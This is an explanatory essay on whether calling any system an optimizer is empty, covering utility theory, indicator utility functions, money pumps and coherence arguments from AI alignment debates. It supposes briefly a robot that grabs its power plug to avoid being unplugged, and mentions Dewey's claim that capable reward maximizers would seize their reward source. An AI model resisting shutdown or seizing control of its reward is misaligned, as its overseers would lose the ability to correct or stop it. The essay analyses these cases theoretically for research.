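# The objection that every physical process optimizes some target chosen after the fact

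## What the objection says and the ideas it uses

To say that a system optimizes is to say that it brings about outcomes that rank high on some target. Economists say this about shoppers, biologists about wings and eyes, physicists about light rays, and computer scientists about chess programs. The objection is that such claims are empty because, whatever happens, someone can afterwards choose a target on which that outcome ranks highest, so the word "optimizes" adds nothing to a description of what happened.

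Suppose a stone rolls down a hillside and stops in a ditch, and an observer says it was optimizing for that exact spot. Nobody can refute this by looking at where the stone stopped, but the observer would have made the same claim about any other spot where it came to rest. The observer has used a post-hoc target, which is a goal, ranking or utility function that someone writes down after seeing the behaviour, so that the behaviour scores best by that standard.

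In *Defining optimization*, Dovetail, a research group that works on the theory of agents, lists such "trivial optimization targets" among the difficult cases for a definition. The group expects a good definition to clear the matter up, and does not think these targets seriously threaten its own definitions. That seems right for the stone. It is less obvious for a shopper or an eye, where the investigator starts without a target and can only find one by looking at what the shopper buys or what the eye does.

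### The parts of an optimization claim

Dovetail's *Optimization* defines an optimizing system as one whose trajectory goes up "a given state ordering". The difficulty comes mostly from the word "given". A claim that something is optimizing requires a system (the stone), a space of outcomes (the places where it might stop), a ranking of those outcomes, and a set of alternatives that could have happened instead. Someone who may choose any of these after the fact can usually make the claim true.

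One can cheat by choosing a convenient ranking or, less obviously, a convenient set of alternatives. On any ranking, a stone that rolls down a pipe with a single exit ends up in the best place it could have reached, because it could have reached only one. A ranking on which every place ties has the same effect, since every place is then jointly the best.

Quantifying the claim helps only if someone has ranked the outcomes beforehand. When the outcomes have probabilities, researchers often measure optimization in bits as −log₂ p, where p is the probability of an outcome at least as good as the actual one. Suppose the hillside is divided into 1,024 patches and, unrealistically, a loose stone is equally likely to stop on any of them. If the target is the ditch, which covers 128 patches, a stone that stops there scores log₂(1,024/128) = 3 bits. If the target is the exact patch where the stone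 stopped, the score is 10 bits. Dividing each patch into 1,024 smaller ones raises that score to 20 bits, although the stone is in the same place. The post-hoc target scores higher only because the calculation uses the chance of hitting a patch named in advance (1 in 1,024 for the original patches), when the chance of hitting a patch named afterwards is 1.

### States, histories and policies

"Outcome" can mean a state, which is how the world is at one moment, or a history (also called a trajectory), which is the whole sequence of states, observations and actions. The stone lying in the ditch is a state. The stone working loose, bouncing off a root and rolling into the ditch is a history, and many other histories end in the same state. Someone who ranks only final states can't prefer one history to another unless the difference shows in the final state, but someone who ranks whole histories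 can prefer any history to any other.

A policy is a rule that specifies what a system does after every possible history, including those that never occur. Take a simple lift. At each step its button is either pressed or not, and the lift then either moves or stays. Before its first decision there are 2 possible histories. Before its second there are 8 (a button signal, a move or a stay, another button signal), and before its third there are 32. A policy for three steps therefore has 42 entries, one for each possible history, and there are 2⁴² such policies, or about 4.4 trillion. A single run of three steps reveals 3 of the 42 entries. The other 39 describe what the lift would have done after other histories, and one can learn them only by running it again under other conditions or by inspecting its wiring.

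### Utility and the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for better outcomes. If a person can compare every two options in a finite set, and the comparisons never run in a circle, then some set of numbers reproduces the person's order. Infinitely many other sets do too, because only the order counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows with an example that such numbers can't be used to rank gambles. An even chance of utility 2 or 4 averages 3, and an even chance of 0 or 5 averages 2.5, so the first gamble ranks higher. Replacing the 5 with a 10 keeps the outcomes in the same order but raises the second gamble's average to 5, so the second gamble now ranks higher.

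The remedy is to ask about gambles directly. In the encyclopedia's example, someone choosing a holiday prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can offer this person a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the odds until the lottery is exactly as attractive as a certain trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, and we set Amsterdam's utility at 0 and Cardiff's at 1, then Bangkok's utility is 0.75. We can choose the zero point and the unit freely, as with temperature, so utilities of 1 for Amsterdam, 4 for Bangkok and 5 for Cardiff would do equally well. To get a lottery's expected utility, we multiply each prize's utility by its probability and add the results.

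This assumes that people value a lottery at the average of its prizes, which needs an argument. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern supplied one in 1944. They started from preferences among lotteries and asked what those preferences must be like for such an average to describe them. Their theorem uses four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
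- Transitivity: an agent who finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, finds C at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it remains so when both come mixed with the same chance of some third thing, C.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function on the outcomes such that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility. Decision theorists call preferences that satisfy axioms of this kind coherent. One common defence of transitivity is the money pump, a series of trades in which an agent with circular preferences keeps losing money. The theorem proves that a utility function exists, but not that the agent computes or contains one.

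Not every set of preferences passes. The economist Maurice Allais found a pattern that fails, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents using a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| Lottery 2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Lottery 3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Lottery 4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

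Many people prefer lottery 2 to lottery 1, because it is certain, and also prefer lottery 3 to lottery 4, because the odds are poor either way and the prize is bigger. If they were maximizing expected utility over amounts of money, the first preference would mean that 0.34·u($2,400) is greater than 0.33·u($2,500) + 0.01·u($0), and the second would mean that it is smaller. Both can't be true, so the claim that a person maximizes expected utility over amounts of money can be false, and it is false for the many people who have both preferences.

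It is false as long as the outcomes are amounts of money. Someone may reply that going home with nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 is a worse outcome than going home with nothing from a long shot. If these two kinds of $0 have separate utilities, the contradiction disappears. This may be a fair description of regret, but the theorem places no condition on what counts as an outcome, so a claimant who may split outcomes at will can make choices that looked inconsistent fit the theorem. If the outcomes are entire histories and the world contains no chance, the axioms rule out very little, because continuity and independence concern lotteries and the other axioms require only that the outcomes be ordered.

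### Three versions of the objection

People state the objection in several ways and often switch between them mid-argument. The versions make different assumptions, so an answer to one may not answer another.

In the history version of the objection, any single run of events comes out on top under some ranking. The research group AI Impacts writes in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* that any history of behaviour is consistent with the agent being coherent, since the agent could have a utility function that rates that history above all others. Ronny Fernandez's *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) extends the point to every object in the universe, since each perfectly maximizes the function that gives 1 to the actual consequences of its behaviour and 0 to any others. Both arguments require only that the person claiming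 optimization may rank whole histories, or consequences described in equal detail, after they have happened. Watching for longer doesn't help, because some ranking also puts the longer history on top. An answer has to restrict when that person may choose the ranking, or what the ranking may depend on.

In the policy version, any policy is optimal for some utility function. This is a stronger statement because it covers all 42 entries in the lift's table, not just the 3 that a run reveals. An investigator could test the lift in every possible situation, write down the complete table, and still find a utility function that the lift maximizes, such as one that rewards it for doing what the table prescribes. So knowing what a system would have done in other situations, which seems to be the evidence the history version lacks, is not enough by itself to defeat the policy version. The construction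 needs a utility function that can depend on the entire past and on the action. If the function can depend only on the current state of the world, there are policies that no such function singles out as best.

The dynamics version does not involve choice. It holds that any physical dynamics, meaning any law by which one state follows another, tends towards some target. Wolfram Science, the online edition of Stephen Wolfram's *A New Kind of Science* (2002), comes close to this claim in a historical note on purpose, which states that whenever a physical system satisfies an implicit equation, one can view the constraint as a kind of purpose. An implicit equation here is a condition that the behaviour has to meet, rather than a rule for producing the next step. For example, a stone at rest meets the condition that its velocity is zero, so one could say that its purpose is to stay still.

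Whether the dynamics version is true depends on how strictly we define "tends towards". A stone placed anywhere on a level floor stays where it is, so the only set of places it ends up in from every starting point is the whole floor. If a target has to be smaller than the range of starting points that lead to it, the stone has no target and the dynamics version is false. The history version is still true of the stone, because some ranking puts lying at that exact spot all afternoon above everything else it could have done.

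### Grue and targets drawn to fit

It is hard to answer the objection by writing a rule that allows only natural targets, such as "low ground", and bans contrived ones, such as "forty centimetres from that fence post". The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed why in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Suppose t is the start of 2036. A thing is grue if and only if it is green and someone examines it before t, or it is blue and nobody examines it before t. (No emerald has to change colour to be grue.) Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The generalizations "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but the first implies that the emeralds nobody examines before 2036 are green, and the second implies that they are blue.

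Goodman had an answer to the natural reply that grue is artificial because its definition mentions a date. He defined "bleen" in the same way as grue, with the colours swapped. People who grew up with grue and bleen as their basic words would define a green thing as one that is grue and examined before t, or bleen and not examined before t, so for them the definition of green would mention a date. Goodman's solution was that green is better entrenched, meaning that people have a long record of successful predictions with it. Many philosophers have wanted a firmer basis than a fact about which words people have used.

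Targets can have the same defect. One example is the target "low ground before Friday, the hilltop from Friday on". Every stone that rolls into the ditch between Monday and Thursday fits this target as well as it fits "low ground". A gerrymandered target is one whose boundary someone has drawn around whatever happened, without following any feature that people would otherwise pick out, much as a politician draws an electoral district around the right voters. This is a separate fault from being post-hoc. A geologist who thinks of "low ground" only after seeing three stones in a ditch has a post-hoc target, but it isn't gerrymandered, and she can test it on the fourth stone. The Friday target is contrived even if someone announces it on Sunday, before any of the stones roll.

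### False claims and empty ones

The Friday target can at least be tested. It implies that stones will start to collect on the hilltop on Friday, and they will not. The claim that the stone was optimizing for wherever it ended up cannot be tested, because it would have been true no matter where the stone went. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1934 that a scientific theory has to exclude some possible observations, and this claim excludes none. Fernandez compares it to blaming an event on a witch who lives down the street. That explanation is always available, but nobody could have used it to predict the event.

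A false claim can be answered with a counterexample, such as a stone on the hilltop. An empty claim has no counterexamples, so the only useful reply is to ask what it was supposed to rule out. Whether a claim is empty often depends on whether the utility function is chosen before or after the behaviour is known. The claim "For every behaviour there is some utility function that it maximizes" can be true without excluding anything, because the function can vary with the behaviour. "This behaviour maximizes that utility function" can be wrong if the function was specified beforehand. The objection succeeds against people who have established only the first claim but talk as if they had established the second.

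A claim can change from falsifiable to unfalsifiable during a conversation. Someone might say that stones on this hill head for the lowest ground. A stone that lodges on a ledge halfway down is a counterexample, so the claim is false. If the person replies that this particular stone must have been heading for the ledge, they have made the claim unfalsifiable, though nothing about the stone has changed.

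## The twitching robot and the utility function that scores whatever it does

The policy version of the objection rests on a short proof. For any complete policy, we can define a utility function that gives 1 for what the policy does and 0 for everything else. The policy maximizes this function, which is called an indicator utility function. Several people have published this construction since 2011 for quite different purposes, and the differences between their versions matter.

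### Three forms of the construction

Daniel Dewey gave the proof in an early version of *Learning What to Value* (2011), a paper on how to design very intelligent agents with acceptable goals. He compared two designs. A reward maximizer acts to get as much reward as possible from its surroundings. An "O-maximizer" (the O stands for observation) has a utility function over its own history of observations and actions, and picks the action with the highest expected utility. Dewey had argued that very intelligent reward maximizers would all tend to seize control of the source of their rewards. O-maximizers have no common pattern of behaviour, because one can write any agent as an O-maximizer.

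To prove this, let A be the rule that gives an agent's action at each step, given everything it has done and observed so far. Define a utility function that equals 1 if every action in a history is the one A gives at that point, and 0 otherwise. An O-maximizer with this function gets 1 if it follows A at every step and 0 otherwise, so it behaves exactly like the original agent. Dewey called the construction trivial.

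Seven years later, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, used a very similar function for reassurance. They proposed to train AI systems on a reward that a separate model learns from people's feedback, and they wanted to show that a suitable reward exists. Let H be the set of histories in which the system avoids all the kinds of misbehaviour that they list. Now reward the system every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to H. Any policy that collects the most reward then keeps its history in H. (Strictly, this assumes that some policy can stay in H whatever the surroundings do. If staying in H takes luck, no reward can guarantee it.)

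Many policies may stay in H, so this reward does not pick out one agent's behaviour. It does if we restrict H to the histories in which every action is the one a particular policy prescribes. Leike and colleagues did not think the reward's existence settled much in practice, because a model might be unable to represent the reward or might need more feedback to learn it than people could supply.

The best-known form comes from the AI researcher Rohin Shah, whose blog post *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) cites the paper by Leike and colleagues as an earlier source. Shah's function is U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. The scores are added up over all steps, so an agent that departs from the policy once loses one point, whereas under Dewey's function it would lose its whole score.

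### An example with two rounds

Suppose a robot faces a lamp. In each of two rounds the lamp shows red or green, and the robot then twitches or stays still. As with the lift, a policy has one entry for each possible history, here 2 + 8 = 10, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies. To make sure that ours has no purpose, we can fill in the entries by tossing a coin:

| What has happened | Light now | Action |
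|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Red | Twitch |
| Nothing yet | Green | Still |
| Red, twitch | Red | Still |
| Red, twitch | Green | Twitch |
| Red, still | Red | Twitch |
| Red, still | Green | Still |
| Green, twitch | Red | Still |
| Green, twitch | Green | Still |
| Green, still | Red | Twitch |
| Green, still | Green | Twitch |

A robot that follows this table scores 1 in each round under Shah's function, so it scores 2 for every sequence of lights. A robot that always twitches scores 1 if the lights are red then red, 2 if they are red then green, and 0 if the first light is green. If the four sequences are equally likely, it averages 0.75.

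Each of the two rounds scores at most 1, so no policy can average a total above 2, and the policy in the table always gets 2, whatever the chances of red and green. Suppose another policy first departs from the table after a history that arises with probability p. When that history arises, the policy scores 0 for that round, so its average total is at most 2 − p. For example, a policy that differs only after "red, twitch, green" averages 1.75.

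Four of the table's ten entries cover what to do after a first action that the policy never takes, such as staying still at a red light. A robot that follows the table never uses them. So 2⁴ = 16 policies, including the original, share the six entries that can come up, and all of them score 2 every time. The other 1,008 score less for at least one sequence of lights. To separate the 16, we have to start the robot partway through, as if it had already stayed still at a red light, and score only the second round. With these starts included, every deviation from the original policy lowers the score after some history.

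Narrowing 1,024 policies to 16 counts as log₂(1,024/16) = 6 bits, by the measure used for the stone on the hillside. But to write the function down we had to supply six entries of the table, at one bit each, so specifying it also took 6 bits and the indicator function compressed nothing. Utility functions are normally a compact way to describe choices, as Shah explains in a later comment. With 10 outcomes there are 45 pairs to choose between, but if the choices are transitive, a ranking of 10 items covers them all. If the choices also satisfy the other von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, 10 numbers cover infinitely many lotteries too.

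### The robot that just twitches

Shah's main example is a robot that constantly twitches. In the comments, Shah adopted a reader's suggestion to picture it as a random number generator connected to motors. Nothing inside it calculates a utility. Shah also mentions an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with "A", and one that follows a table of randomly chosen actions, much like the lamp robot. The behavior of each one maximizes an indicator function that assigns 1 to whatever that agent does and 0 to everything else.

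Fernandez stresses in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* that the robot is not trying to twitch as much as possible. If someone reached for the power cable, a capable machine that maximized its number of twitches would have a reason to protect it, but the random number generator would carry on as before until the power went off. Even then, someone determined to call the robot a maximizer could say, as Shah describes, that it must have been maximizing a function that gave 1 to its breaking down at that exact moment.

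Shah was criticizing an argument that a very capable AI system will have coherent preferences, that we should therefore model it as maximizing expected utility, and that such maximizers are dangerous. If the twitching robot also maximizes expected utility, then not all such maximizers are dangerous. The robot could even contain an excellent model of the world that has no effect on its motors. Shah agrees that nobody would build such a robot, but points out that this is a fact about the people who build machines and isn't implied by any theorem about preferences. A long debate followed over what else coherence arguments might establish.

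Shah treats the worry about slightly wrong utility functions in the same way. Suppose an indicator function gives 1 to a set of good histories and, by mistake, to a history in which somebody needlessly stubs a toe. The function is slightly wrong, but the worst possible result is a stubbed toe. The worry makes more sense for a function that is wrong about something general, such as whether people care if their experiences are real.

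### The repair

A co-author of the 2018 paper described a gap in Shah's version in the comments. Suppose a run lasts at most ten rounds, the robot can end it early by stopping, and its policy is "stop now, but if you are somehow still running, twitch in every later round". A robot that follows this policy stops in the first round and earns 1. A robot that twitches in the first round earns 0 for that round, but if it keeps twitching it earns 1 in each of the other nine, because the policy prescribes twitching there. The function was supposed to favour the policy, but it gives 9 to the robot that broke it and 1 to the robot that followed it.

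The twitching robot has the same problem. Suppose someone will unplug it after the third round unless it grabs the plug in the second. If it twitches throughout, it scores 3. If it grabs the plug, it scores 0 in the second round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 9. Maximizing Shah's function here requires grabbing the plug, so a robot that only twitches does not maximize it.

Shah's function can be fixed by giving the robot no further utility once it departs from the policy. The robot that failed to stop then scores 0 against 1, and the one that grabbed the plug scores 1 against 3. The function now agrees again with Dewey's, under which a single wrong action disqualifies the whole history. It also matches the version in the 2018 paper, with H restricted to fit one policy, because no later action can bring a disqualified history back into H.

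Shah accepted the point and explained that the post had assumed endless runs, for which either version works. That is true if later rounds count for less than earlier ones, because every lapse then lowers the total. But Leike and colleagues also allow an agent to maximize its average reward, and a single lapse in an endless run doesn't change the average. Shah's original function would then not penalize the lapse, so the repair is useful for endless runs too.

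The drawback of this repair is that once a robot has taken a wrong action, everything it does afterwards scores 0, so all its options tie. The four entries in the lamp table for what to do after a wrong first action no longer affect any score, even if we start the robot partway through. The comment's author connected the repair to the wider question of whether a policy needs to specify actions for impossible histories at all. If we want those entries to count, and the run has a known maximum length, a large penalty for each wrong action works better. In the ten-round game, if each wrong action loses 10 points, a robot that fails to stop gets at most −10 + 9 = −1, which is worse than 1, and a robot that has already gone wrong still does best by following the table again.

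### Coin tosses and constant functions

The policies so far fix a single action after every history, but a policy can instead assign probabilities to actions. Suppose a robot twitches with probability 0.9 and stays still with probability 0.1, and let t and s be the utilities of twitching and staying still. Its expected utility is 0.9t + 0.1s, a weighted average that can't exceed the larger of t and s. As *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) explains, expected utility is linear in a policy's probabilities, so for any random policy, some deterministic policy does at least as well. The robot maximizes expected utility only if t = s, in which case always twitching and never twitching do too.

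A coin-tossing policy can therefore tie for best, but no utility function over what happens can make it strictly best. The closest fit gives 1 to every action the policy sometimes takes and 0 to every action it never takes. If the robot never jumps, jumping scores 0, but the function doesn't capture how often the robot takes each of its other actions. A robot that takes the same actions at different odds, such as twitching half the time, scores just as well.

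Counting the toss as something the robot observes avoids this problem. "Twitch unless the generator shows a zero" is then an ordinary policy with one action for each history, so the indicator function works on it again. One could treat Shah's random number generator this way. Whether the robot tosses coins or only reacts to them then depends on where the observer draws the line between the robot and its surroundings, and the observer can also choose that line after the fact.

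The constant utility function gives everything the same number, so every policy maximizes it, with or without coins. An agent that is indifferent between all lotteries has consistent preferences, so the function also satisfies all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. For the lamp robot, it makes all 1,024 policies optimal and therefore carries 0 bits, compared with 6 for the indicator function.

The constant function is enough to show that "it maximizes some utility function" excludes nothing, and it is simpler than the indicator function. The indicator function is useful if someone responds by banning constant functions or requiring that the behaviour beat at least some alternatives. It satisfies both rules because it ranks a deterministic policy strictly above every policy that ever behaves differently in an actual run.

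### The Texas sharpshooter

Richard Kennaway and Tim Tyler argued about Dewey's function on the forum LessWrong in 2011 and 2012, years before Shah's post. When people there denied that humans have utility functions, Tyler replied that any computable agent has one. He had given essentially the same proof before seeing Dewey's, and was pleased to have a paper to refer doubters to. Tyler (2011) recommended the paper on Usenet that April, in a thread headed *Learning What to Value*. Kennaway called the resulting function the "Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function", after the man who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the bullet holes.

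Kennaway's main complaint was that the function can't be used to predict what the agent will do, because it can be calculated only in hindsight. For the same reason, the agent can't use it to choose. Kennaway compared it to a theory of physics that assigns "true" to whatever happens. Tyler replied that if an agent is computable, another computer can run the same rule from inputs to actions, and that putting this rule inside a utility maximizer gives a model that does what the agent would do in the same environment.

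Whether Kennaway or Tyler is right depends on what the observer knows. Someone who has watched a single run of the lamp robot has seen two entries of its table. A function written from that run assigns 1 to those two actions but gives no basis for filling in the other eight entries, so Kennaway's complaint is correct in this case. Someone who has the robot's program can write a function that predicts everything the robot will do, as Tyler said, but could have made the same predictions from the program alone.

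Kennaway made this second point by describing how the model works. It runs a copy of the agent to see what the agent would do, labels that action with a 1, and does it. The label has no effect on which action the model takes. Tyler answered that without the labels the model would not be a utility maximizer, and there would be no proof.

Dewey's O-maximizer and the twitching robot are different machines. If engineers built the O-maximizer as described, its labels would affect its behavior, because swapping the 1s and 0s would make it do anything except what the original agent does. The twitching robot has no labels to swap. In a Usenet reply to Tyler, Curt Welch argued that a real O-maximizer would need hardware to calculate its expected values, and that a sufficiently intelligent one could tamper with that hardware. The twitching robot has no such hardware. Dewey's proof establishes that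 a maximizer could imitate any agent, but not that every agent contains a maximizer.

Other people on the forum had a better argument for utility functions. One pointed out that infinitely many of them fit any given behaviour, and that some are simpler and more useful than others. Another argued similarly that if people violate the axioms, the functions that fit them start to look ridiculous, and might include a strong preference for sneezing at 3:15:03 pm on October 8, 2011. But if we give functions with shorter descriptions a higher prior probability, ones like the sneezing function should not dominate, because people mostly act for comprehensible reasons. When challenged to prove this, the participant said it was an informal observation about the world. That seems the right kind of support, since an observation about people could have turned out false.

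Tyler rightly pointed out that a model wrapped in a utility function takes hardly any more computation than the original. But wrapping can never produce a simpler function, because the wrapped model contains the original plus a few extra lines. If an agent does have a utility function much shorter than its table of actions, someone has to discover it by studying the agent. *Agents and Devices* (2018) is one attempt to distinguish such agents from things that fit a utility function only by construction.

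### Testing the lottery argument

Kennaway also made a more technical argument based on the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, which is about lotteries. People can hold lotteries in the real world, and the indicator function assigns a 0 or a 1 to whatever then happens. This seems to leave no room for the intermediate values that a lottery ought to have. Kennaway added that the values of a genuine utility function must fill a whole interval, so a function with only the values 0 and 1 can't satisfy the axioms.

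The argument fails on the theorem's own definitions. *Math for AI safety* (2026) defines a lottery as a probability distribution over outcomes, and the utility function as one that assigns a number to each outcome. The outcomes can be whole histories. Dewey's function for the lamp robot assigns 1 to a history that follows the table and 0 to any other, so a lottery with a 30% chance of a history that follows the table has an expected utility of 0.3. The expected utilities of all the lotteries fill the interval from 0 to 1, although each history has a utility of 0 or 1. Ranking lotteries by expected utility satisfies all four axioms, whatever numbers the outcomes have.

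A utility function that assigns only 0 or 1 can still handle real lotteries. A ticket with a 30% chance of paying $1 always pays either $1 or nothing, but its expected payment is 30 cents. Similarly, if someone spins a wheel in front of the robot, the spin becomes part of the history. Each possible history has a value of 0 or 1, but the expected value before the spin can be anywhere between them. Kennaway's argument seems to confuse a lottery's expected value with the value of its outcome.

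The Allais choices don't refute the function either, since it can treat each choice as an outcome of its own.

Still, Kennaway's complaint has some merit. In the holiday example, Bangkok's utility of 0.75 came from asking a person about gambles. Nobody has offered the lamp robot gambles over its own histories, and many of those histories contain actions that it never takes. Shah's function gives 0, 1 or 2 points for a two-round run, so getting one round right is worth exactly half as much as getting both right. A function with the values 0, 1.9 and 2 would fit the robot's behaviour equally well. The construction reverses the theorem's order by starting with the numbers and making up the preferences between lotteries from which the theorem would derive them. Tyler partly agreed, conceding that the wrapper does not prove that a human maximizes *expected* utility.

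### What follows from the label

If all we know about a system is that it can be modelled as a maximizer, we can infer only what is true of all maximizers, including the twitching robot. Someone who argues that all maximizers gather resources or resist being switched off has to explain why the robot does neither. It already gets the top score under Dewey's function by twitching, and more money or electricity couldn't raise that score. The argument needs another premise, for instance that the system's utility depends on how the world turns out and that more resources would increase that utility. Evidence for such a premise has to come from elsewhere, such as what people want machines for and how they train them.

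The label also doesn't imply that the system contains a utility function. But Shah would expect a system that explicitly represents and maximizes a utility function to pursue goals most of the time, because a function that fits inside a machine must be relatively simple.

With two observations and two actions per round, the table for a run of 134 rounds has more than 10⁸⁰ entries, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no machine could store an arbitrary table of that length. The author who proposed the repair took this as a reason to expect real intelligence to involve some goal-directed behaviour. Shah replied that the randomly twitching robot is still possible, since it needs no table. Limits on size rule out nearly all policies, but "always twitch" is among the shortest that remain, so a short description does not show that a system has a goal.

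## The traveller who goes in circles and preferences over whole histories

It may not matter much that a utility function fits a twitching robot, since nobody expects the robot to be rational. The usual example of irrational behaviour is someone who pays to get back to where they started. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (Ngo, 2019) describes a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco, ending up $150 poorer. If some utility function fits even this, it is hard to see what behaviour could count as incoherent under the theory.

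### Cities, wallets and whole trips

Suppose that outcomes are cities. A traveller who pays to go from San Francisco to San Jose must prefer San Jose. If the traveller then pays to go on to Berkeley and back to San Francisco, they must also prefer Berkeley to San Jose and San Francisco to Berkeley. A utility function for these preferences would need u(San Jose) > u(San Francisco), u(Berkeley) > u(San Jose) and u(San Francisco) > u(Berkeley). Together these make u(San Francisco) greater than itself, so no such function exists.

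Suppose that outcomes are whole trips. A traveller who starts with $1,000 can stay at home and keep it, stop in San Jose with $950, stop in Berkeley with $900, or complete the loop and have $850. Completing the loop is a single choice among four histories, and a single choice can't be circular. A utility function that assigns 1 to the loop and 0 to the other histories fits this choice. So do less contrived functions, because people often enjoy a trip that ends at home. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, imagines an airline that sells someone a flight to Paris and a flight back, then boasts that it exploited the customer. A bus on a circular route also burns fuel to end up where it began, but its owners don't mind, because they care about the passengers it carried on the way.

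In an intermediate description, an outcome is a city together with the money in the traveller's wallet. The three purchases no longer form a circle, because San Francisco with $850 is a different outcome from San Francisco with $1,000. If the traveller's preferences are transitive, the purchases imply a preference for San Francisco with $850 over San Francisco with $1,000. That preference is strange, but none of the axioms forbids it. To call the traveller incoherent, we have to add the assumption that the traveller prefers more money to less.

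### What a money pump needs

The traveller's loop is a money pump, a series of trades that philosophers use to argue that preferences should be transitive. It works on people with circular preferences who will pay a little for each swap. The trader doesn't need to know anything the customer doesn't.

This simple pump fails if the customer looks ahead. Suppose the traveller prefers the cities in a circle, as above, and knows that the three tickets will be offered in order and that no others will follow. In Berkeley, the traveller would buy the ticket to San Francisco. The traveller in San Jose foresees this and stays there, because going to Berkeley would mean ending up in San Francisco, which is worse than San Jose. The trader sells only one ticket, to a city the traveller likes better. Philosophers have designed other series of offers that exploit people who look ahead, but these need further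 assumptions about how those people reason.

Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) argues that no theorem proves that incoherent agents can be exploited. Thornley criticizes an argument with two premises. The first, which is attributed to theorems, is that an agent will pursue dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximizing expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is never worse and is sometimes better. The second premise is that very capable agents will avoid dominated strategies, and the argument concludes that we will be able to represent them as maximizing expected utility. Thornley replies that the theorems people cite for the first premise do not state it. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, for example, connects four axioms with a utility function and is not about losses. Only arguments such as money pumps connect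 the axioms with losses, and these are weakest for completeness, the axiom that an agent can compare any two options.

A traveller can't rank a week in San Francisco against a week in San Jose. Adding $10 to the San Jose trip would decide the choice if the traveller were indifferent, but the traveller still can't rank the two. Holding a ticket for San Jose plus $10, the traveller swaps it for San Francisco, since neither is better. The traveller then swaps San Francisco for San Jose without the $10, for the same reason, and has lost $10. Thornley proposes a rule against choosing anything worse than an option one has already turned down. Under this rule, the traveller who has given up San Jose plus $10 refuses plain San Jose and so avoids the loss, while still being unable to rank the two cities.

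To follow the rule, the traveller has to remember earlier choices. A traveller who started with San Francisco could accept plain San Jose in exchange, but one who gave up San Jose plus $10 to get San Francisco could not. Whether the rule allows the trade depends on the traveller's history, and here that prevents a loss of $10.

One critic of Thornley's essay called its title straightforwardly wrong and said that anyone who rejects these arguments needs a more compelling case against completeness. The complaint about the title is mostly about wording, since Thornley does not deny that the theorems are true. The substantive question is whether incomplete preferences have to leave an agent worse off, and in this example they don't. Thornley's objection is also separate from Shah's, and both could be right. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Shah starts by accepting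 that an agent who departs from expected utility theory must be following a dominated strategy. He denies only that satisfying the theory gives an agent goals.

### Broome's tourist

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome used the example of a tourist called Maurice to discuss the underlying problem. Given two options at a time, Maurice chooses Rome over mountaineering because mountains frighten him, home over Rome because sightseeing bores him, and mountaineering over home because staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences therefore form a circle.

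Maurice can defend himself by saying that staying at home is restful after turning down Rome but cowardly after turning down the mountains. If these are different outcomes, his preferences form a line, with restful home at the top, then Rome, then the mountains, and cowardly home at the bottom. Philosophers call this move fine individuation, and it is the same move that made the Allais choices consistent.

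Maurice has a good reason for distinguishing the outcomes, but the same method works just as well with bad reasons. Suppose we describe every outcome by what the person chose and what they turned down. Three options then give three pairwise choices and six outcomes, and no outcome appears in more than one choice. Transitivity constrains only choices that share an outcome, so it rules nothing out here. With ten options there are 45 pairwise choices and 2⁴⁵ (about 35 trillion) ways to answer them. All of these satisfy transitivity under this description. If the outcomes are just the ten options, only the 3,628,800 sets of answers that come from a ranking do, which is about 1 in 9.7 million.

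The philosopher James Dreier explained in 1996 why watching Maurice more closely won't help. For his preferences to be transitive, Maurice must prefer restful home to cowardly home. But nobody can offer him that choice, because which kind of home he can have depends on the alternative he is offered. Dreier calls such preferences impractical, meaning that no possible behaviour could reveal them, and concludes that a person's practical preferences alone can never show that the person is intransitive. Shah read Dreier's essay after writing the blog post and found basically all of the post's technical content in it.

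Broome's remedy is to add rational requirements of indifference. Two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. If it is rational for Maurice to care about cowardice, he has two different ways of staying at home and his preferences are coherent; otherwise he has only one, and his preferences are circular. Similarly, Ngo's traveller is coherent if the loop was a pleasant day out, but not if its only attraction was that it used exactly three tickets.

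This makes transitivity a real constraint again, but the constraint depends on a judgement about what is worth caring about. Broome accepted that dependence and used it to argue against the view that reason requires only consistency and leaves people free to want anything. Dreier's own solution demands less. We can ask Maurice whether he was distinguishing two ways of staying at home, and if he says they are the same to him, his preferences are inconsistent by his own account. This test works for a person who answers honestly, but not for a random number generator connected to motors, which can't answer.

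### Ngo's attempt to rank states

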